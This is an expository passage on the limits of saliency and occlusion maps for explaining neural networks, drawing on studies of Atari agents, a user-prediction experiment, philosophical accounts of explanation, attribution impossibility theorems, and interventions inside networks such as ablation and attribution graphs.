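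They then watched videos of the maps for agents that played Pong, SpaceInvaders and Breakout better than people, covering three episodes of 2,000 frames each, and described the strategies they saw. The Pong agent beat the computer opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, the map was bright at the agent's own paddle and dark almost everywhere else, even at the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves, which works because the game always responds in the same way. From watching the game without the maps, they had thought that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

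This may be right, but the maps have another possible explanation. The agent has a memory, and the researchers blurred only the current frame. If the agent worked out the ball's position from earlier frames, blurring the ball in the current one would have little effect, and the ball would be dark on the map. Changing the ball's path and checking whether the agent still returned it would distinguish the two explanations.

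In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how often researchers run tests of that kind. They reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 used maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about game-playing agents. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment. Some would be hard to test at all, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

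Atrey and colleagues propose writing each claim in a fixed form: certain objects are bright on the map, so the agent has learned to represent something, which leads to a particular behaviour. The next step is to change the game itself. Moving an object inside the game produces a normal picture of a different situation, whereas blurring pixels can create a picture the game would never show. They used Toybox, a version of some Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. They trained their own agents on Breakout and Amidar, and made gradient maps, blur maps like those of Greydanus and colleagues, and maps made by covering whole objects with the background colour.

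In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall so the ball can get behind it and destroy many bricks at once. The maps can be bright at a tunnel, and people often take this to mean that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, a tunnel in another place should be bright too. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways and mirrored the scene. The tunnel became dimmer when it moved left and brighter when it moved right, and moving the ball and paddle along with it didn't restore the pattern. The brightness evidently depended on the tunnel's location and not only on its presence.

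This counts against a general ability to find tunnels. But the test measured the map, not where the ball went, so it doesn't rule out that the agent sometimes aims at a tunnel. An agent might also have learned to aim only at tunnels in the places where it usually makes them. The agent tested here had no memory and was not the one Greydanus and colleagues studied, so the result doesn't directly refute their account.

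In Amidar, a game that resembles Pac-Man, the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. The on-screen score was often as bright on the maps as the player, so perhaps the agent used it to keep track of where it was in the game. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero now and then, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because it died early, but the score's brightness on the map over time stayed close to normal.

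The map therefore correctly showed that the agent's choices depended on the score, but not what the agent used the score for or how badly a given change would disrupt its play. Atrey and colleagues report weak correlations between the change in brightness and the change in reward. They say that all but one of the correlations for the object maps were insignificant, but their own figures show that three of the four were significant. Even so, no correlation exceeded 0.29 across all three kinds of map, so brightness accounted for at most about 8% of the variation in reward.

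The last test was whether enemies become brighter as they get closer to the player, as they had seemed to. The paper reports no correlation between distance and brightness, but in the blur maps for 1,000 frames of ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were nearer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the effect was significant for only one of the five, and it was weak. Watching more frames of ordinary play would not have revealed this. Something else that varies during the game, such as the player's position, may explain the original correlation.

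Atrey and colleagues conclude that maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it on their own. Greydanus and colleagues give a good example of exploring. Their agents played MsPacman badly, and the maps were bright at the corridors but dark at the ghosts that the player should avoid. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it, which probably explains the pattern in the maps.

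### Whether maps help people predict a network

If maps convey how a network typically behaves, people who have studied some of them should be able to predict its answers to new inputs. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants first saw images with the network's answers and, in most groups, one type of map. They then predicted which of two answers the network would give for new images, shown without maps. There were three such sessions, and about 30 people in each group for each task.

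The tasks represent different reasons for wanting an explanation. In one, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and participants could discover this bias. In another, a network classified leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The last used ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified. Some participants saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of what generally stands out in a picture, made without the network. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three sessions. Guessing would give about 50%.

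| Maps during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Control, made without the network | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Gradient map | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Occlusion maps helped a good deal with the huskies and wolves, and somewhat with the leaves. On the ImageNet photographs, none of the six methods improved predictions more than slightly, and people who had seen occlusion maps did slightly worse than people who had seen none. Colin and colleagues measure a method's usefulness by dividing accuracy with the maps by accuracy without them, which gives occlusion 1.22, 1.10 and 0.92 on the three tasks. They name SmoothGrad as the most useful method, although Grad-CAM has a higher average score across the three tasks.

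The pattern makes sense if a map mainly shows people where to look. A bias towards the background is easy to describe once we know that the background matters. When a network mistakes one object for another, the bright patch may be on the object in both the correct and the incorrect cases, and the viewer still has to guess which property of the object misled the network. Colin and colleagues found that measures of how complex a map is, and of how hard it is to identify what the bright area contains, predicted such failures better than the standard tests of faithfulness, none of which predicted when a method would help people. A faithful map can teach people very little, though faithfulness still matters because a misleading map could teach them the wrong rule.

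Greydanus and colleagues had asked an easier question. They showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents that played almost identically. The first agent had learned to copy an expert player's moves from hints placed at the top of the screen, and the second had learned without useful hints. When asked which agent had the more robust strategy, 35.5% of the students chose the second after watching the plain videos, and 58.1% did so after watching the same videos with maps. Every student saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may come from a second viewing. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem by using different people for each condition. The students also had to recognise a cue in a fixed and conspicuous position, much like the snowy background, and maps seem to help most with cues of this kind.

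### A procedure for sampling and reporting

For a claim about what a network usually depends on, these steps cover the main risks:

1. Write down which inputs the claim is about, for example all chest X-rays from two hospitals, before looking at any maps.
2. Decide how rare a cue you want to be able to find, and draw about 3/*p* random cases. Do this separately for each class, each source of images, and the network's correct and incorrect answers. Take only one case from each patient or video.
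3. Make every map with the same score, patch size, filling and colour scale, and keep the dull and confusing ones.
4. Sort the maps by eye or with clustering, and count how many show each pattern. If 3 of 59 maps are bright on a tag, report the count and the range it supports, which is roughly 1% to 14% of cases. If you show an average, show the spread and the separate groups next to it.
5. Turn each important pattern into a prediction about the network's answers. Test it on new cases by removing the cue, adding it where it was absent or moving it, and report how many answers change.
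6. Print a random selection of the maps, and say how you chose any other examples.

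## Judging whether a map explains how the network works

A random sample of occlusion maps, backed by tests on new images, can show that a network usually labels dogs by their heads. The maps don't show how the network gets from the pixels of a head to the answer "dog", because they cover only a tiny part of its possible behaviour and contain no information about the steps that produce a score.

### What 197 scores leave undetermined

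If we divide a photograph into a 14-by-14 grid and hide one patch at a time, making the map takes 197 runs of the network, one for each of the 196 patches and one for the untouched photograph. Even if we always fill hidden patches the same way, we could hide them in 2¹⁹⁶ combinations, or about 10⁵⁹. Any two networks that give the same 197 scores have the same map, no matter how much their scores differ on the other combinations. For example, a network that outputs "dog" if either of two dogs is visible has a blank map, and so does a broken network that outputs "dog" for every image.

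If the effects of the patches simply added up, the map would determine the scores for all other masks. Each score would be a constant plus one weight for each visible patch. That makes 197 unknowns, and the map's 197 scores are just enough to find them. If pairs of patches can also interact, there are 19,110 more unknowns, and the map contains no information about them. So anyone who uses an occlusion map to predict the effect of hiding several regions at once is assuming that the effects add up, and the map can't support that assumption.

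We can test the assumption by hiding ten random patches together, subtracting their *R* values from the original score to predict the new one, and comparing the prediction with the network's output. If the predictions are accurate for a few dozen random sets, the map is probably a fair summary of how this photograph's score responds to moderate damage. Otherwise, the map shows only how the score changes when each of the 196 patches is hidden alone.

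### One function, two computations

More masks reduce the first problem, but even all 10⁵⁹ scores wouldn't show how the network computes them. Suppose a network has to return the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*. It could use either of these formulas, where ReLU(*z*) is the usual name for max(0, *z*):

- ReLU(*a* − *b*) + *b*
- (*a* + *b* + |*a* − *b*|)/2

A network that uses the ReLU formula starts from *b* and adds the amount by which *a* exceeds it. One that uses the average formula takes the average of the two numbers and adds half the gap between them. For inputs that are never negative, the two networks always give the same output, so they share every occlusion map and every gradient map. But they respond differently if we reach inside and silence the part that compares *a* with *b*, by setting its output to zero:

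| *a* | *b* | Either network, intact | ReLU(*a* − *b*) silenced | \|*a* − *b*\| silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the outputs fall to 0 and 0.5, which distinguishes the networks. With *a* = *b* = 1, silencing does not change either network's output. The results of experiments on internal parts therefore also depend on the choice of input.

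The difference can matter in practice when inputs fall outside the range we tested, even though the answers are the same within it. Suppose the ReLU network also passes *b* through a ReLU unit on its way to the output. The unit has no effect while *b* is positive or zero. But for *a* = −2 and *b* = −1, it turns *b* into 0 and the network returns 0, while a network that computes the average formula returns −1. Someone could have predicted this failure from the network's steps, but not from maps made only from non-negative inputs, however many they had.

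In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) describes an experiment by Hupkes and colleagues (2018) on networks that read expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) one symbol at a time. A network could work out each bracket when it closes, which gives −1, then 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. Or it could keep a running total and flip signs where necessary, which gives 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. If the network makes no mistakes, we can't tell from its answers which strategy it uses. But the intermediate results differ, since when the inner bracket closes, the bracket strategy gives −1 and the running total is 6.

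Hupkes and colleagues trained a second network to read such values from the first network's internal activity, and the results fitted the running total better. Zednik points out that this technique does not let us change the network's behaviour. It also leaves some doubt about whether the network follows that strategy, because a value can be readable from a network's activity without the network using it.

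### Which question a map answers

Zednik separates four questions about a computing system, following David Marr's levels of analysis for cognitive science. The first is what the system does, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. The second is why it does this, meaning which regularity in its surroundings the outputs follow. The third is how it gets from input to output, and the fourth is where in the hardware this happens.

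Zednik thinks that heatmaps answer what-questions in detail and sometimes answer why-questions, but that answering how- and where-questions requires looking inside the network. For example, in a story that is probably apocryphal, a network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks by the weather, because the photographs of friendly tanks were all taken on a sunny day. A heatmap that was bright on the clouds would have explained why the network gave its answers, but not how it detected clouds.

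Zednik discusses heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation, but the argument also applies to occlusion. The claim about why-questions needs some caution. In another example, the bright pixels on the map of a handwritten 2 look like a 2, and Zednik takes this as evidence that the network answers "2" because the image depicts a 2. But any map that is bright wherever there is ink, including the output of an edge detector, will look like a 2.

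People also need answers to different questions. An applicant who is refused a loan usually wants to know which facts about them counted, while an engineer repairing the system needs to know how it combines those facts. A map can be enough for the applicant but of little use to the engineer.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, instead distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a system follows, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data. Having one does not guarantee having another. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, so the results can be wrong even if the algorithm and the code are both correct. We can also know a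 small neural network's code well enough to trace every number from input to output and still lack functional transparency, because we don't understand why the network classifies an image correctly.

Creel also argues that the transparency of single predictions is no substitute for the transparency of the model. A program might have one path that anyone can follow, such as the one that immediately produces an error message, while the rest is far too complex to understand. An occlusion map shows only how the result changes when the input changes, without tracing even one path.

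Even so, Creel gives local explanations some credit. Her example is LIME applied to a system that diagnoses patients, where it might explain a diagnosis of flu by listing "sneeze, headache, no fatigue". The system never builds this list or the linear model behind it, but the list identifies the features that mattered most to the decision. Creel counts this as a partial form of functional transparency. Such a list can also expose mistakes, for instance by showing that the system treats a toe injury as an important symptom for predicting short sight. An occlusion map probably deserves similar credit, or slightly less. LIME's linear model is a rule that we can apply to nearby inputs, whereas the values in an occlusion map become a rule only if we assume that they can be added together.

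Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, doubt that such partial results will ever combine into an account of the whole. Each method picks up one kind of information, much as an EEG measures the brain's electrical potentials but can't show its structure. The results also remain unconnected unless researchers plan their experiments to fit together. They think global methods have the same limitation. A plot of one feature's average effect on the output covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, but it doesn't show how the model's parts work together. By this reasoning, a large random sample of occlusion maps explains the mechanism no better than a single map does.

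Kästner and Crook illustrate the problem with CLIP, a network trained to predict which text accompanied a given picture on the internet. If someone sticks a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP can classify the apple as a phone. An occlusion map that highlighted the label would be correct, but it wouldn't explain why the label affected the classification more than the apple did. Goh and colleagues (2021) examined the network's internal units and found some that respond to both images and text. If the same units respond to a phone and to the word "phone", that would help explain why CLIP can mistake the labelled apple for a phone. We should then also expect other labels to cause similar errors on other objects.

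The CLIP example is strong for explanation but weaker for prediction. Someone who had only the map could discover the same weakness by putting twenty other labels on twenty other objects, just as researchers tested their ideas about Atari agents by moving objects in the game. The internal finding adds a reason to expect the result beforehand. It is also incomplete as an explanation, because units that respond to both words and pictures may not cause the wrong answers. We would have to change their activity to find out.

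### The case for local and approximate explanations

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) defend local explanations by first separating explanation from understanding. They argue that neural networks are already explainable, because we can deduce a network's output from its function and its input. This deduction counts as an explanation even if it is far too long for anyone to follow. People still lack understanding, and interpretation means replacing one explanation with another that is easier to understand.

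An interpretation can be partial, explaining the same result in a simpler way, or local, explaining only some of the results. For example, if a network has learned to output |*x*|, the absolute value of its input, the simpler rule *f*(*x*) = *x* correctly explains all its outputs for positive inputs. Erasmus and colleagues treat an account of which pixels most affected a single classification as an extreme case of local interpretation. Such an account provides counterfactual information because it identifies the features that would change the output if we altered them.

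On this view, a map can be legitimate without revealing the whole mechanism, just as the rule for positive inputs doesn't have to mention negative ones. But the rule *f*(*x*) = *x* is also correct for positive inputs to a ReLU unit and to a network that copies its input. For an input of −1, the system in the example returns 1, the ReLU unit returns 0 and the copying network returns −1. A local interpretation is safe only if people remember which inputs it covers, and a heatmap doesn't show this.

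*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends explanations that are only approximately right. Scientists often rely on simplified models that are false in known ways, and Oh argues that explanations of trained networks can have the same status if researchers state the explanations' limits and test their implications. Oh calls this bounded factivity.

Oh's main example is a study by Klein and colleagues (2024), who trained networks to detect type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue. Explanations of the networks highlighted certain structures, which led the researchers to a hypothesis that they tested by measuring those structures directly. The measurements supported the hypothesis, showing that islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones, were significantly closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes after accounting for age, sex and body mass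 index.

This is good evidence that approximate explanations can be useful in research, but it doesn't show that these explanations described the network correctly. The islets could be closer to fat cells in these patients even if the network had responded to something else nearby. Oh is much more concerned with understanding the disease, or whatever else a network was trained on, than with understanding the network. Oh also acknowledges that the paper relies on a single case study and gives no measurable standard for how approximate an explanation may be.

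Oh is therefore often answering a different question from Kästner and Crook. A biologist can use a map to find something worth measuring without caring how the network works, and Kästner and Crook accept that single methods are useful for narrower purposes. They describe the two kinds of research as complementary and say that studying a network's internal organisation may be worth the effort only when the stakes are high.

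They do disagree about what approximation can achieve. Oh thinks an explanation can provide real understanding even if we don't know the complete mechanism. Kästner and Crook argue that some social aims, above all safety, require knowing how the parts work together, because nobody can test a network on every possible input. Their example is an airport weapons scanner with a weakness like CLIP's. This case differs from the biologist's partly in how much harm a misleading map can do. The biologist's experiment would fail, while the people who approve the scanner may discover the error only after someone has carried a weapon through.

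However, this argument for looking inside depends on how much of the network researchers can explain. Explaining one mechanism in the scanner would help them little more than explaining one photograph, since the failure could come from another part. Oh also cites mathematical results showing that finding concise circuits inside a network is typically intractable, so explanations of the mechanism may have to be approximate too.

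### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* examines whether the values in a map can reveal how the output would respond if a feature changed within some range around its present value, for example whether the output would rise or fall if the feature increased. This is a more modest question than how the network works.

The paper treats this as a statistical test. A user looks at the map and decides between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting the second. Both are worst-case figures, which means that they refer to whichever network with that behaviour is hardest to judge. The main theorem states that

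specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the map and flips a coin already reaches this limit, with a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, so using the map is not guaranteed to be better than guessing.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. It also assumes that the method's reference, such as a black image, at least sometimes lies outside the range in question. The type of network must be flexible enough to have any chosen behaviour inside the range and a different, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

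A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose there is one feature with a value of 1 and the reference is 0. Completeness then requires the feature's value on the map to be *f*(1) − *f*(0), which is 1 for all of these functions:

| Function | *f*(0) | *f*(1) | Behaviour around *x* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0 | 1 | Rises |
| 3*x* up to ½, then 2 − *x* | 0 | 1 | Falls |
| 2*x* up to ½, then 1 | 0 | 1 | Stays flat |

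The proof similarly keeps the function's behaviour near the input fixed and changes it elsewhere to give the map any value we like.

The theorem doesn't cover plain occlusion, because plain occlusion is not complete, but an occlusion map is no better than the methods it does cover at showing how the score responds to small changes. If we replace the feature with 0, the occlusion value is also *f*(1) − *f*(0), so it is 1 for all three functions in the table. The same construction works in a network with many inputs if the output depends on only one of them.

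Because a worst-case theorem would matter little if the problem did not arise in typical networks, the paper also considers a very simple family of functions, *f*(*x*) = *ax*ⁿ − *x*, where *a* is drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a suitable reference, the value a complete and linear method gives at *x* = 1 differs in sign from the slope more than a quarter of the time.

Experiments on eight datasets gave similar results. The researchers trained ten networks on each, changed features by up to 10% of their range in either direction, and compared the network's response with what the map suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at finding which direction of change raises the output and at telling whether the output responds much at all. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images no method was much better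 than guessing. The image features were single pixels, so this result doesn't show how well the methods would do with larger regions.

According to the paper, the gradient is guaranteed to show whether the output is sensitive to a feature, as long as the change is small enough. For larger changes, the paper recommends deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the network many times on the relevant inputs. Occlusion can be a direct test of this kind when what we fill the covered area with suits the question, as when we erase the hospital tag from an X-ray.

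### Changing parts inside the network

To compare explanations of how a network works, we usually have to intervene on its parts, as with the two formulas for the larger number. Zednik describes an experiment by Bau and colleagues (2018) on networks that generate pictures of churches. They looked for internal units that were active where trees appeared. Silencing these units removed trees, and activating them added trees, without spoiling the rest of the picture. They also improved the pictures by silencing units that produced unwanted patterns.

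Ablation, like occlusion, has the problem of what to put in place of the missing part. Setting a unit to zero may create a combination of activity that never occurs in normal use, and later layers may respond to that unusual combination. Using the unit's average activity instead, or its activity for another image, changes the comparison, just as a different filling does in occlusion.

With CLIP, we could combine a map with an internal experiment. The map would show that the label mattered, so we would compare the apple with and without it. With the label on the apple, we could record the activity of the units that respond to both phones and the word "phone", then run the network on the bare apple with those units set to the recorded values. If the answer changed to "phone", their activity would be enough to produce the error. If silencing them with the label in place restored the answer "apple",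 the error would also depend on them.

Kästner and Crook give a more complete example of research into a mechanism. Olah and colleagues studied units in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves. They followed the connections back through five layers, with about 50,000 parameters, and found that simple filters combine into line detectors and early curve detectors, which combine into the curve units. They also tested the units with artificial curves in different colours, to rule out that the units responded only to particular curved objects. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand according to this account, and it responded very much like the original.

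Kästner and Crook consider the hand-built network a severe test, one that the account would probably have failed if it were wrong. But a similar response alone can't prove that two networks use the same steps, as the two formulas for the larger number show. The account is convincing mainly because the researchers had already read the steps from the original weights. It covers only an early part of the network, so it doesn't explain how InceptionV1 recognises a dog.

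In 2025, researchers began using attribution graphs to map the steps behind individual answers from large language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) trained a substitute for some of a model's layers, made of units that are easier to interpret than ordinary neurons. For each prompt, a graph shows which of these units were active and how they influenced one another and the answer. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and the graph had a path through units that represent Texas. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

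Removing words from the prompt could show that the answer depended on "Dallas", but not that the network took an intermediate step through Texas. But each graph describes a single prompt, so it is local in the same sense as an occlusion map. The substitute also learns to reproduce the outputs of the layers it replaces and could do this by different steps, so interventions in the original model, such as exchanging Texas for California, are essential. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

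Redundancy also occurs inside the network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was removed, a later layer often compensated for the loss. This effect, called self-repair, can make a part that normally contributes a lot to the answer look unimportant.

Suppose a network's output is *u* + *v*, where *u* is 1 and *v* = ReLU(1 − *u*). Normally *v* is 0 and *u* produces the whole output. If we set *u* to 0, *v* rises to 1 and the output stays the same. Setting *v* alone to 0 doesn't change the output either. The two dogs in the photograph were both visible from the start, but the backup *v* becomes active only after *u* is silenced, so it would be easy to miss in a record of the network's normal activity.

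We can detect such a backup by holding *v* at its normal value of 0 while we silence *u*. The output then falls to 0, which shows how much *u* was contributing. In a real network, we record the activity of the later layers during a normal run and hold it fixed during the ablation. If the output falls much further than it did in the ordinary ablation, the later layers were compensating.
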